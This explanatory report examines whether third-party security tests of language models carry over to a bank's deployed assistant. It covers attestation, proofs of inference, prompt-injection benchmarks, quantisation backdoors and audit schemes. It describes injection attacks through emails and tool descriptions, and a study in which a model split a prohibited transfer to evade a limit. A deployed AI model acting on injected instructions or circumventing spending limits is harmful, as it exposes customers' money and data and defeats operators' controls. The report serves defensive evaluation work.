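Each step begins with an enclave starting from published software and creating a new key pair. The chip signs the public key together with the software's digest. The provider or tester verifies this signed statement and encrypts its files so that only this enclave can read them.

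**Preparing the model.** In this optional step, the provider sends the full model to the enclave, which compresses it through quantisation. The chip signs the digests of the full and compressed models together, and the enclave publishes the signed statement in a transparency log.

**Running the audit.** The provider sends the compressed model to a new enclave, and the tester sends the test code and data. The bank's tester would send the scoring program and the 520 emails, which could stay secret. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and publishes a single overall result. The chip signs the digest of the model together with the digest of the test code and data.

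Schnabl and colleagues write that the signed statement also binds the result, but their pseudocode signs only the two digests and publishes the result separately. In a system built exactly from the pseudocode, an attacker could change 12 successes to 0 without invalidating the signature. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that avoids this problem by signing a digest of the score as well as those of the model, the tokenizer and the test set.

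**Answering users.** Another enclave downloads the earlier statements and includes them in its own. The provider loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's digest doesn't match the one in those statements. A user then sends an encrypted prompt. The user receives the answer with a signed statement that binds together the model's digest, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. If an answer exposed a weakness that the audit had missed, the bank could show this statement to a regulator.

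Nobody can check such a statement by sending the prompt again, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains that the signature is still useful because it links this particular answer to the attested system, although it doesn't show that the model would always answer the same way.

Sharif's draft standard has a simpler way to sign answers. When a host starts a model, it signs a record containing the weights' digest, a hardware attestation and a public key. It then signs every answer with the matching secret key. The draft has no record type for test results, but if the bank's tester put the same digest in the subject of its own statement, the bank could match the test to the answers without a combined system.

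### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU. They ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering summarisation, general knowledge and toxic conversations. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model with 16-bit weights on an ordinary cloud GPU produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000 tokens.

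The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but the prices in its table give about 48 times for the enclave ($5.80 divided by $0.12). The lower figure matches the cost of running the software on a similar processor without an enclave ($2.61 divided by $0.12).

At these rates, 520 answers of a thousand tokens each would take more than three days in the enclave and cost about $30. On the GPU they would take 43 minutes and cost 62 cents. A tester could accept the enclave's speed and cost, but it would be too slow for a bank's customers, who would wait almost two minutes for a 200-token reply.

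GPUs with secure hardware remove most of this delay. Chantasantitam and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 and an Intel TDX processor. Computing the digests and producing the signed evidence added about 12 seconds to a 7.7-minute knowledge test. It added about a minute when the test questions stayed on the host's disk, because the enclave then had to compute a digest for each question while reading it. Attestation added 29 seconds to a 227-second chat of 50 prompts. Nearly all of that time went to computing the digest of the weights, so attestation would add proportionally less time to longer chats.

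These figures don't include the slowdown from the secure mode itself. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites a throughput loss on an H100 of 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one. *EnclaveX* (2026) puts the extra time for attesting the application as well as the machine at about 1% on a system with an H200 GPU.

Model size is a bigger obstacle than speed, because the largest hosted models need many GPUs. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters and assumed that the weights fit into one GPU's memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that secure GPU systems did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, though NVIDIA had suggested adding this in its next generation.

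### Can a test of a compressed model stand for the full one?

Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model to fit it into the enclave. They argue that a provider could deploy the full model and use the statement from the preparation step to convince others that the audit of the compressed model is "a valid approximation". But the statement proves only that the compressed weights came from the full ones, not that the two models behave alike.

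Their own measurements are too imprecise to show this. They sent 500 prompts from the toxicity benchmark to each of the 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions and counted 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers. The counts are close, but 12 in 500 is compatible with any true rate from about 1.2% to 4.2%, so one version could be twice as toxic as another without the test detecting it. The benchmark also provides little evidence about attacks, because only 1.78% of its prompts, or about nine in 500, are jailbreak attempts.

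Sharif also cites research in which attackers deliberately built models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved after compression, with a success rate of 88.7%. An enclave would have compressed such a model correctly and signed a true statement about it. Sharif proposes recording how much compression changed the weights in each layer, because an unusually large error may reveal tampering. A small error doesn't guarantee unchanged behavior, since a small change in the weights can be enough to make a model obey an instruction it would have refused.

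The dangerous case for the bank is the opposite one, where the compressed model resists all 520 emails but the full model, which answers the bank's customers, does not. The simplest remedy is to test the version the host will serve. If the full model doesn't fit into the enclave, the tester could at least send the same emails to both versions outside it and publish the differences, but readers would have to trust the tester's comparison.

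### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it ran a computation correctly while keeping some of the inputs secret. For a language model, the secret inputs are the weights. The provider publishes a digest or similar commitment to them, then computes a proof that a model with those weights gives a particular answer to a particular prompt. Anyone can verify the proof without trusting the host or a chip maker.

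South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to test results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The provider proves each answer in a test and publishes the proofs with the score. If a user later doubts an answer, the provider has to prove that a model with the same digest can produce it. Because proofs are slow, South and colleagues suggest "predict, then prove", in which the user gets the answer at once and the proof later. If proving every answer is impractical, the user can demand proofs at random, which will probably catch frequent substitutions but not rare ones.

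In 2024, generating these proofs was too slow to be practical. The largest language model South and colleagues tried had 250,000 parameters, and the proof for a single token took 2,781 seconds. *DiFR* (2025) cites a similar time for a later system with a model about 28,000 times as large.

Two systems from 2026 are far faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one that proved a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. It also describes the other, Anthropic's FlashProve, which handles the 400.7-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick.

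| System | Model | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds |
| System cited in *DiFR* | Llama 2 7B | 2,646 seconds |
| Sable, by Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.023 seconds |
| FlashProve, as described by Solberg | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | 0.009 seconds |

The hardware differs, and the last two figures are averages over long texts. By default, FlashProve checks the choice of only one output token for each text the model reads, whereas Sable checks every token of a reply.

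Proofs still require far more computation than secure hardware. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to read the same text. The price of proving a test's answers is now modest, though proving every answer to every customer would cost far more. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per request, proving 520 answers from a 32-billion-parameter model would cost about $33. The proofs would take up 68 GiB, and checking them on one processor core would take about 2.7 hours.

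Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, so they gradually leak information about the weights. Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would be exposed after about 20,000 proofs. A single test would stay well below that number, but a busy support assistant would not. FlashProve does hide the weights.

Both systems have the same problem as the compressed model in the enclave. They prove the behaviour of a version that calculates with whole numbers, while hosts normally run models with floating-point numbers. The most probable token in Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. Unless the host serves the whole-number version, a proven test result applies to a model that customers never use.

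Song, an independent researcher, proposes to prove what the host runs by recording the ordinary calculation and checking randomly chosen parts of it. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. That might be acceptable to a customer checking whether the provider is saving money with a cheaper model, but it is a poor fit for security, because a few tokens determine whether an assistant calls the refund tool. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the prototype took about 103 times as long as inference, so Song suggests proving about 1% of answers.

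### What commercial hosts offer

By late 2026, companies could rent secure GPUs, but customers of hosted models could still verify little. Chantasantitam and colleagues list Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure among the clouds that support such GPUs. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, using evidence from four vendors. Commercial technology already existed for fifteen of them, but the assurance they gave varied substantially.

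Some providers use attestation internally. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an August 2026 overview by an IT company, describes Google's Private AI Compute, which gives a server its credentials only after checking the server's attestation. Google checks the attestation against its own internal list, so this protects against a tampered server but not against Google. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a similar design, which they called a sketch of early research. In it, a key server releases keys only to machines with the expected software.

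noze names no host that ties a security test to its attestation, although the overview doesn't cover Azure, Apple or the smaller companies that specialise in attested inference. What an auditor can get from Amazon Bedrock, according to noze, is a log of requests and answers, which the customer has to switch on. A log shows that a call took place but not which weights answered it.

Proofs are beginning to reach the market too. The startup Attestable announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and reported proving 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. noze points out that the company called these alpha results and had published nothing that would let others reproduce them.

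The bank therefore has a practical way to tie the test results to the running model only if it is willing to change models. For an openly available model that fits on one GPU, the tester can compute the digest of the weights and include it in the signed test record. The bank can then rent a secure GPU, or find a host that offers one, and check that the attested digest matches the one in the record. For a closed model on cloud host C, the bank has to ask whether the host will attest the weights and whether the provider will give the tester their digest.

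### What the bank still has to trust

Hardware attestation moves much of the bank's trust from the host to the chip maker. Schnabl and colleagues list several kinds of attack that have broken enclaves, including manipulated memory modules and side channels, which reveal secrets through traces such as patterns in encrypted memory. After a repair, users can reject statements from the old software, because each statement includes the software's digest. But NVIDIA does not claim that the H100 protects against sophisticated physical attacks, and Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels from their threat model. This is a significant gap if the bank doubts the host, which owns the machines and can open them.

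In the Nitro prototype, Amazon is both the host and the maker of the secure hardware, so a customer who distrusts Amazon gains little from its signature. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers and letting each reader choose which maker to trust. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the weights or the test.

The chip signs a digest of the test code without checking what the code does. If the tester keeps the code secret, the bank sees only the digest and has to rely on someone who has read the code. In the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, the tester and a regulator agree on the code and data beforehand. Without such a review, a harness whose assistant never opens an email could produce a result of 0 in 520 with a valid attestation. Zero-knowledge proofs don't solve this problem either, and South and colleagues accept that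 an attested result is only as useful as the evaluation behind it.

Finally, the signature covers only what happens inside the enclave. The bank's system prompt can be part of the signed input, but its email system and refund tool run outside it, and the host's filters may too. Blue41 got bunq's assistant to produce a phishing message, and an enclave would have signed that message as a genuine answer from the audited model.

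## Deciding which results carry over to an application and what to test again

The hypothetical bank's tester attacked a sample assistant that could read emails and send replies. The bank's own assistant has different instructions, looks up customer records and pays refunds. Some differences change how the model responds to an attack, and others change what a successful attack can do. The bank therefore has to decide separately for each possible harm whether the tester's result still applies.

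### Testing a single model call

An application sends its whole input with every call, so two applications that send the same text to the same model with the same settings should get the same range of answers. This is the best case for reusing a result, and Bazinska and colleagues built their benchmark, b3, around it. They freeze an agent at the one call where the attack reaches the model, instead of running the complete agent. They call the frozen state a threat snapshot, which is unrelated to a model snapshot. It specifies the full text the model would receive, where the attacker's text goes, and a rule that scores the model's output from 0 to 1.

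In one of the ten scenarios, a legal assistant has just retrieved a court filing with hidden instructions to email protected witness details to an outsider. The scoring rule compares the email the model tries to send with the one the attacker wanted. This requires only the model's tool call, so the test needs no working email system. Each scenario has three levels of defence: a basic system prompt, a stricter one, and the basic one with the same model also acting as a judge.

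Of the 194,331 attacks that players submitted in the game, 10,935 succeeded. Bazinska and colleagues retried these on the seven models used in the game and kept the 210 strongest, which gave 21 for each scenario. They then sent each scenario's 21 attacks to every model at all three levels, five times each. The vulnerability score is the average over these 3,150 attempts:

```
V = (1/30) Σ [ (1/21) Σ [ (1/5) Σ score ] ]
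     scenario      attacks     repeats
     and level
```

The 210 attacks scored 0.56 on average, compared with 0.18 for the weaker set that Bazinska and colleagues published, so a score of 0.34 doesn't mean that 34% of ordinary attacks succeed.

Of the 34 models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning switched on was the most secure. Reasoning, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, improved the scores of most models, although two of the smallest, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did worse with it. Model size made no significant difference without reasoning and only a modest one with it. The reasoning setting is therefore part of the tested configuration, and a bank that switched reasoning off to save money could no longer rely on results obtained with it on. All 34 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the method is now more useful than the ranking.

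In a check directly relevant to reuse, they created ten more scenarios with similar attack routes but different applications and goals, and had a language model adapt the attacks. The new ranking of models had a correlation of 0.75 with the original, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When they adapted the attacks back to the original scenarios, the correlation was only 0.57, so weaker attacks alone can change a ranking considerably.

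### What b3 leaves out

In b3, tool definitions appear as text in the model's input, and one scenario includes a poisoned entry in a chatbot's memory. But b3 doesn't run the tools, enforce permissions or measure how an attacker's text gets into a memory or a document store. A model would get the same score whether its refund tool pays anyone or needs a manager's approval.

The benchmark also doesn't cover attacks that need several steps. For these, Bazinska and colleagues suggest using one threat snapshot per step and taking the lowest score as a lower bound on the overall risk, because attackers may have other routes. But the lowest score is too high as an estimate for the route itself, because every step must succeed. If a hostile email got its instructions into the assistant's summary 20% of the time, and such a summary triggered a refund 10% of the time, the lowest score would be 10%,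 but the attack would succeed in only 2% of attempts.

The choice of model can matter little when an attack exploits an ordinary software flaw. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) examines attacks through hooks, which are commands that an agent's software runs automatically at certain events. In three of the seven agent programs tested, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, the attacks' success rate hardly varied with the model (a standard deviation of at most 2.5 percentage points). Choosing a model with a perfect b3 score would therefore have done little to protect those three programs from these attacks.

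### System prompts

The company Writer fine-tuned the openly available model GLM-5.2 to create Palmyra x6, a model for agents. In *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*, Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026) tested it on 500 expert-written prompts that ask for help with weapons, terrorism and crime. On a scale where 100 is safest, Palmyra scored 67.0 with Writer's system message and 55.4 without it. The message hardly affected the scores on harmless requests, which were 96.4 and 97.4.

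Writer's service adds this message automatically, so a tester who used the service would get the better figure without writing any safety instructions. That figure would be too optimistic for a developer who ran the same weights without the message.

Instructions can also help against prompt injection. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that carry out computer tasks while reading files and messages that contain attacks. To compare defences, they chose 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Without a defence, 58.2% of the attacks succeeded. Explicit instructions to ignore injected commands reduced this to 14.3%, but the effect on the agents' work varied. With the instructions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed many more of its tasks, while Gemma 3 12B's completion rate fell by 16.9 percentage points.

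The bank should therefore read the sample system prompt attached to its test record. If that prompt includes a warning about hostile emails and the bank's own prompt doesn't, the result of 0 in 520 may be too favourable. The bank could copy the warning but would still need to check that it works alongside the bank's other instructions.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the original tester did not test the resulting model. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models on four ordinary tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, using data that was not intended to be harmful. The average attack success rate across all models, tasks and three sets of harmful prompts rose from 32.21% to 39.91%.

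The average combines changes in opposite directions. After training on the news articles, the success rate rose from about 41% to 60% for Qwen2.5-1.5B but fell from about 23% to 20% for GLM-4-9B. So a developer who fine-tunes a model can't even tell from the provider's result whether security has improved or worsened. The change was small for Palmyra x6. Without the system message, it scored three points lower than GLM-5.2, and Du and colleagues consider the two scores nearly identical.

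### Filters and other added defences

Adding a defence can make an application less safe, so the inherited attack success rate isn't necessarily a worst case. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, paraphrasing incoming text to disrupt hidden instructions reduced the average success rate by 16.3 points, but raised it for two of the five models. With two widely available filters, Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, about 44% of the attacks still succeeded, compared with 58.2% without a defence. Their developers made these filters for conversations, and they worked poorly on instructions hidden in an agent's files.

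A defence can also help against one kind of attack but make another more likely to succeed. *Enmo Safety* (2026) reports tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without an external safety layer. The layer reduced successful prompt injections from 8.0% to zero, but successful harmful requests rose from zero to between 1.3% and 2.7%, depending on the version of the layer. The tests used only 25 items per benchmark and the differences weren't statistically significant, so the results are a reason to check for side effects but don't prove that there are any.

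There is stronger evidence that the attacker's route matters. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, placed identical attack text either in a tool's output or in its description, which tells the model what the tool does. They tried several defences with three models on simulated banking tasks:

| Defence | Attacks that succeed through tool output | Attacks that succeed through tool description | Normal tasks completed |
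|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeat the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Mark untrusted text with delimiters | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Withhold tools from the model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

A tester who tested only attacks in tool outputs would conclude that repeating the user's request improves security. For an application that loads tools written by strangers, repeating the request might slightly weaken security. The bank writes its own tool descriptions, so its main concern is the text its tools return, such as emails and payment records. Withholding tools stopped every attack, but the assistant also failed at most of its normal work.

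### Tools

Giving a model tools can weaken its refusals even when the request stays the same. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent. The model refused 58% of them as a chatbot, but 3% when they came with a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools and the tool definitions.

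To find the cause, Pan and colleagues measured how well an internal signal associated with refusal separated harmful requests from harmless ones. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. The value was 0.927 for the chatbot, 0.891 after they added the role and instructions, and 0.740 after they added the tool definitions. A chatbot input of similar length gave 0.916, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Most of the effect came from the JSON format of the definitions. Rewriting them as plain text raised the value to 0.885, whereas keeping the format and replacing the words with nonsense gave only 0.776. A difference in how the tested system and the application format their tool definitions can therefore affect whether a result carries over.

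A model that refuses harmful requests well without tools still seems to refuse fewer of them when it has tools. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text, every model's failure rate rose when it had tools, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate without tools, and its rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1%, about as much as that of the smallest open model (66.3% to 71.2%). A developer who adds tools can expect more failures but can't predict how many more.

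Giving a model tools can lead it to break rules even without an attacker. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two older open models on simulated bank transfers, with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. In text-only conversations, Llama 3.1 70B never advised breaking the limit. With a transfer tool, it attempted or made a prohibited transfer in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was worded. In one case, it split a $2,000 request into two $1,000 transfers, which the rules also banned.

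These rates are weak evidence about a current hosted model, but the experiment's design is useful to the bank. Yu and colleagues ran the experiment once with an outside control that blocked prohibited transfers and once without it. For requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of cases when the control was on and completed one in 41% when it was off. A tester who counts only completed payments will therefore miss many attempts, so the bank should find out whether its test record counts attempts or completed payments.

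### Retrieved documents

Many assistants search a collection of documents and add what they find to the model's input. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reports that even one harmless document can noticeably change a model's safety behaviour, and that adding more documents makes the model more likely to answer harmful questions. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) also finds that retrieval lowers refusal rates, and that safety instructions usually restore them only in part.

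A newer experiment shows that the effect depends on the documents. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) asked five open models harmful questions and varied the Wikipedia documents supplied with them. Gemma 3 12B answered 25.7% of the questions accurately without documents, and 74.9% when one of the documents contained the answer. The figure fell to 8.7% with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and to 2.0% with unrelated documents. Part of the fall came from the model replying that it couldn't find the information, rather than refusing to help. That apparent safety could disappear if a developer later added documents that contained the answers.

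Pages about card fees are unlikely to contain instructions for making weapons, so this matters little for the bank. The more serious risk is that retrieval gives attackers another way to attack the application, as payment descriptions did at bunq.

### The software around the model

Developers also choose the agent software, which calls the model and runs its tools. (Researchers often call it a harness or scaffold, but it is different from a tester's harness.) Nguyen and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked in a simple agent program, using the same models in Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) worked again. Some of the others would probably have failed on a second try in the original program too, because a model's answers vary between runs. They replayed only successful attacks, so the comparison doesn't show whether attacks that failed in the simple program would work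 in the other two.

Other experiments also show that the same model can resist attacks better or worse depending on the program it runs in. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested one model on identical malicious setup instructions in two programming tools. Claude Code's check before running a command helped the model catch one attack, while the security instructions in Copilot CLI helped it catch another. *ClawSafety* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the agent program OpenClaw and 48.6% in another, Nanobot.

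An application's attack success rate can therefore be higher or lower than the rate a third party measured. A bank can't assume that its rate will be no higher than the tester's because it added a filter, or no lower because it added a tool.

### Does security belong to the model or the system?

Du and colleagues conclude from the effect of their system message that safety always depends on the system and not just the bare model. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that training can't make an agent's actions safe, because whether an action is harmful depends on whether it exceeds the authority the user granted, and the text the model sees doesn't contain this information. For the bank, the same refund call may be correct for one customer and fraudulent for another. The paper recommends least privilege, which means giving the agent only the permissions it needs and enforcing them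 outside the model.

The opposing view is that some models resist attacks better than others in almost every application. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) provides the best evidence for this view. It reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on 44% to 81% of the other models they were tried on, whereas attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. The b3 results also fit this view, since the same model came first at all three levels of defence. *ClawSafety* supports it too, as the ranking of models in OpenClaw was the same for attacks through emails, web pages and installed skills.

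This view does not hold in general, because the ranking of models can change with the attack route. Sakib and colleagues tested 13 models, which form 78 pairs. Moving the same attack text from tool output to tool description reversed the order of 35 pairs (44.9%). Random rankings would reverse about half, so the result for one route was barely better than chance at predicting which model was safer on the other. On the banking tasks, 55.1% of pairs reversed. Gemini 3 Flash was vulnerable to 8.8% of attacks in tool outputs and 74.6% in tool descriptions, while the figures for GPT-4.1 were 54.9% and 6.8%.

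Models may also rank differently under different agent software. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) compares how well four models follow banking conduct rules in five setups. The model qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first when a reviewer checked its work (93.6% compliance) and last when it had to search for the rules (82.1%). The confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap, so the exact order is uncertain.

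Models differ in ways that persist, but a single score describes those differences badly. Sakib and colleagues used results from three groups of tasks to predict which route was more dangerous for a model on a fourth group, and they were right in 76.9% of cases (95% confidence interval 59.6% to 92.3%). A result broken down by route is therefore more useful to a developer than an overall rate.

The system view better answers the bank's most important question, how much harm an attack could do, because that depends mainly on what the tools allow. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) treats training and permissions as complementary defences, with training protecting the model's reasoning and permissions protecting the point where it acts. A developer can reasonably use model-level results to choose a model, but needs tests of the application to decide what the model should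 be allowed to do.

### Matching results to an application

The evidence suggests a procedure for deciding what to reuse:

1. **List the possible harms.** Describe each as an event, such as "the assistant pays a refund to someone who isn't entitled to it".
2. **Find the closest test for each harm.** The attacker's goal and route should both match. A test of hostile emails is no substitute for one of hostile payment descriptions.
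3. **Mark every mismatch.** Compare the snapshot, reasoning setting, system prompt, filters, tools and their definitions, documents, agent software and permissions. An unknown entry counts as a mismatch.
4. **Decide.** Inherit the result if nothing relevant differs. Inherit it with a condition if a short check or a control outside the model can deal with the difference. Otherwise, test again.

Unknown entries will be common. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. About three quarters included safety information, but it was often a general warning that left out the test method and the kinds of attack that made the model fail. Without those details, a developer can't match an application to the test.

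Not every mismatch matters for every harm. If the bank allowed longer answers than the tester did, the model would probably be about as likely to call the refund tool. The developer has to judge which mismatches matter for each harm, and should write down the reasons so that an auditor can challenge them.

### The bank's decisions

Suppose the model provider has also published two other results for the bank's snapshot. One is a test of harmful requests in plain chat, and the other is a test of whether users can extract a sample system prompt. The bank's table might then look like this:

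| Possible harm | Closest result | Mismatches | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant helps with a harmful request | Provider's refusal test in plain chat | System prompt, tools, documents | Inherit if a short check shows that refusals haven't fallen |
| It reveals its system prompt | Provider's extraction test | System prompt, tools | Inherit if the prompt contains no secrets |
| It obeys instructions in an email | Tester's 0 in 520 | System prompt, refund and lookup tools, customer records in the input | Test again |
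| It pays an unauthorised refund | None | The tester's assistant had no refund tool | Test for the first time, and enforce limits in code |
| It shows a customer someone else's data | None | The tester's assistant had no access to records | Test the lookup tool's access checks and the whole assistant |

For harmful requests, the bank can send the same sample to the bare model and to the complete assistant and compare how often each refuses. A large drop in refusals, like the one Pan and colleagues found, would mean the provider's figure doesn't apply. A small sample could miss a small drop, but occasionally giving a bad answer to a harmful question is a less urgent problem for the bank than giving away money.

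The condition on the system prompt works differently because it makes a leak less harmful instead of less likely. If the prompt contains only instructions that the bank would be willing to publish, the exact leak rate hardly matters. If it contains a password or the rules for detecting fraud, the bank should move them out of the prompt regardless of the extraction test results.

For hostile emails, a new test takes fairly little work with a threat snapshot. The bank copies the full input that its assistant would send to the model after opening an email, replaces any real customer's details with invented ones, and gives the copy to the tester. The tester inserts its 520 attacks and counts how often the model tries to send the wrong reply, look up the wrong customer or pay a refund. The tester doesn't have to publish its attacks, and no money moves. Another clean result would have the same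 statistical limits as the first, but it would apply to the bank's own prompt and tools.

This test covers only part of the refund risk. The bank also needs to run the complete assistant in a test environment, because an attack may take several steps. The refund tool itself should pay only to the account that made the original purchase and require a person's approval above a certain limit. The limit should apply to the total over a period, because the experiment by Yu and colleagues shows that a model can split one large payment into several small ones. With these controls, a successful injection could still cause a wrong refund, but the attacker could not choose where the money goes.

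Protecting other customers' data is mainly a matter of ordinary software security. If the lookup tool accepts any account number, one email that manipulates the model could expose any customer's records. If the tool returns only the records of the customer whose identity the bank has checked, the model can't fetch anyone else's, whatever an email tells it. The bank can test this without a language model by calling the tool as one customer and requesting another's records. It should then test the whole assistant, in case details from one conversation turn up in the next.

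None of the five results carries over unconditionally. That would require a much closer match, such as two of the bank's departments running the same assistant with the same permissions. The bank could also change its assistant to fit the test. If staff handled all refunds and account questions, the assistant would only read emails and send replies, like the one the tester attacked. If it also used the sample system prompt, the same filter and the same agent software, the result of 0 in 520 would carry over almost unchanged, but the assistant would be much less useful.

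## Inheriting test results in audits, contracts and law

Even if the tester's result fits the hypothetical bank's assistant, auditors and supervisors may ask why the bank was entitled to rely on work that someone else did and paid for. Assurance schemes for cloud services and smart cards have dealt with similar questions for years. They let one party use another's evidence within a stated scope, but the relying party still has its own duties.

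### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report is an audit report on a service company's controls, the procedures and technical measures it uses to manage risks. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a "type 2" report contains the company's description of its system, a statement by its management, and an independent auditor's opinion with the tests supporting it. The auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed and worked throughout a stated period. The criteria come from up to five areas: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

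Most service companies depend on suppliers, and management chooses how the company's SOC report treats them. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also tests the supplier's controls, and the opinion covers both companies. Under the carve-out method, the auditor excludes the supplier's controls. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that the company must still describe what the supplier does and which types of controls it expects the supplier to have.

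The report on OneTrust (2025), which sells compliance software, is an example of a carve-out. The software runs on Microsoft Azure, and the auditor did not examine Azure's controls. In the auditor's opinion, OneTrust's controls worked from October 2024 to September 2025 if Azure's controls also worked. A customer who wants assurance about the whole service therefore also needs a report on Azure. Similarly, if cloud host C's report carved out the model provider, the bank could not use a favourable opinion to judge how well the provider protects the weights.

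Both methods also require a list of controls that customers must run themselves, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*. For the bank, the list might include keeping its API keys secret and removing access for staff who leave. If a former employee used an old key to change the assistant, the bank could not use the provider's favourable report as a defence.

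OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists a SOC 2 report for July 2025 to June 2026 that covers four of the five areas. The report omits processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* names Microsoft and Cloudflare among the companies that process data for its API, so a customer should check whether the auditor included or carved out each one.

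None of the five areas that SOC 2 covers includes a measure of how often a model follows malicious instructions in an email. A SOC 2 auditor would look at security tests of the model only if the company had listed such testing as a control, and would then mainly check that the testing took place. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* therefore tells auditors to check whether a supplier's SOC 2 report covered AI-specific risks.

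### Composite evaluation of smart cards

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, is closer to the bank's problem because its evaluators attack the product. A payment card combines one company's chip with another's software. Evaluators can reuse the results of one chip evaluation instead of attacking the chip again for every new application. *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, describes the aim as less work with a high level of confidence.

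The chip's evaluator writes a special report for whoever evaluates the combined product. The template, the Joint Interpretation Library's *ETR for composite evaluation* (2024), requires the exact revision of the hardware and its software libraries, a way to check that revision, and the configuration that the evaluator tested. A table shows which parts of the chip the evaluator attacked and which it only checked for correct operation. In the template's example, the evaluator attacked one cryptographic processor only together with optional software libraries, because the processor has no protection of its own against two kinds of attack. A developer who used the processor without those libraries could not inherit the result.

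Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024) sets these main conditions for reuse:

- The chip has a valid certificate, normally at the same assurance level as the combined product or a higher one.
- The chip report is at most 18 months old when the second evaluator submits its own penetration test results. If several products build on one another, the oldest report counts.
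- If attack methods have changed greatly in the meantime, the certification body can demand a new assessment of the chip before the 18 months are over.
- The second evaluator still tests the combined product and analyses its vulnerabilities.
- The new certification report refers to every report that the evaluator reused.

The rules also limit who can read the chip report, which may contain trade secrets of the chip maker and the evaluator. It goes to the second evaluator and its certification body, who can check the evidence in full without the chip maker having to show it to every customer. The software developer gets the chip's security specification, its user guidance and the public certification report, but not the detailed account of the attacks. If the second evaluator finds a flaw in the chip, it must tell the chip's certification body. The EU's own certification scheme has a corresponding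 document, ENISA's *Composite product evaluation and certification for CC:2022* (2025).

### Why the smart card rules don't fit hosted models

Composite evaluation depends on a fixed component that others can identify. The card's software developer can check the revision of the chip it bought, and the hardware does not change after delivery. The bank cannot check a hosted model this way, so without hardware attestation a certificate for P-large-2026-06-10 would identify only the model's name.

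The other conditions are also hard to meet:

| Condition | Certified chip | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Revision and configuration that the next evaluator can check | Usually a name, with filters and serving software left open |
| Attack methods | Shared documents on attacks and how to rate their difficulty | Each tester chooses its own |
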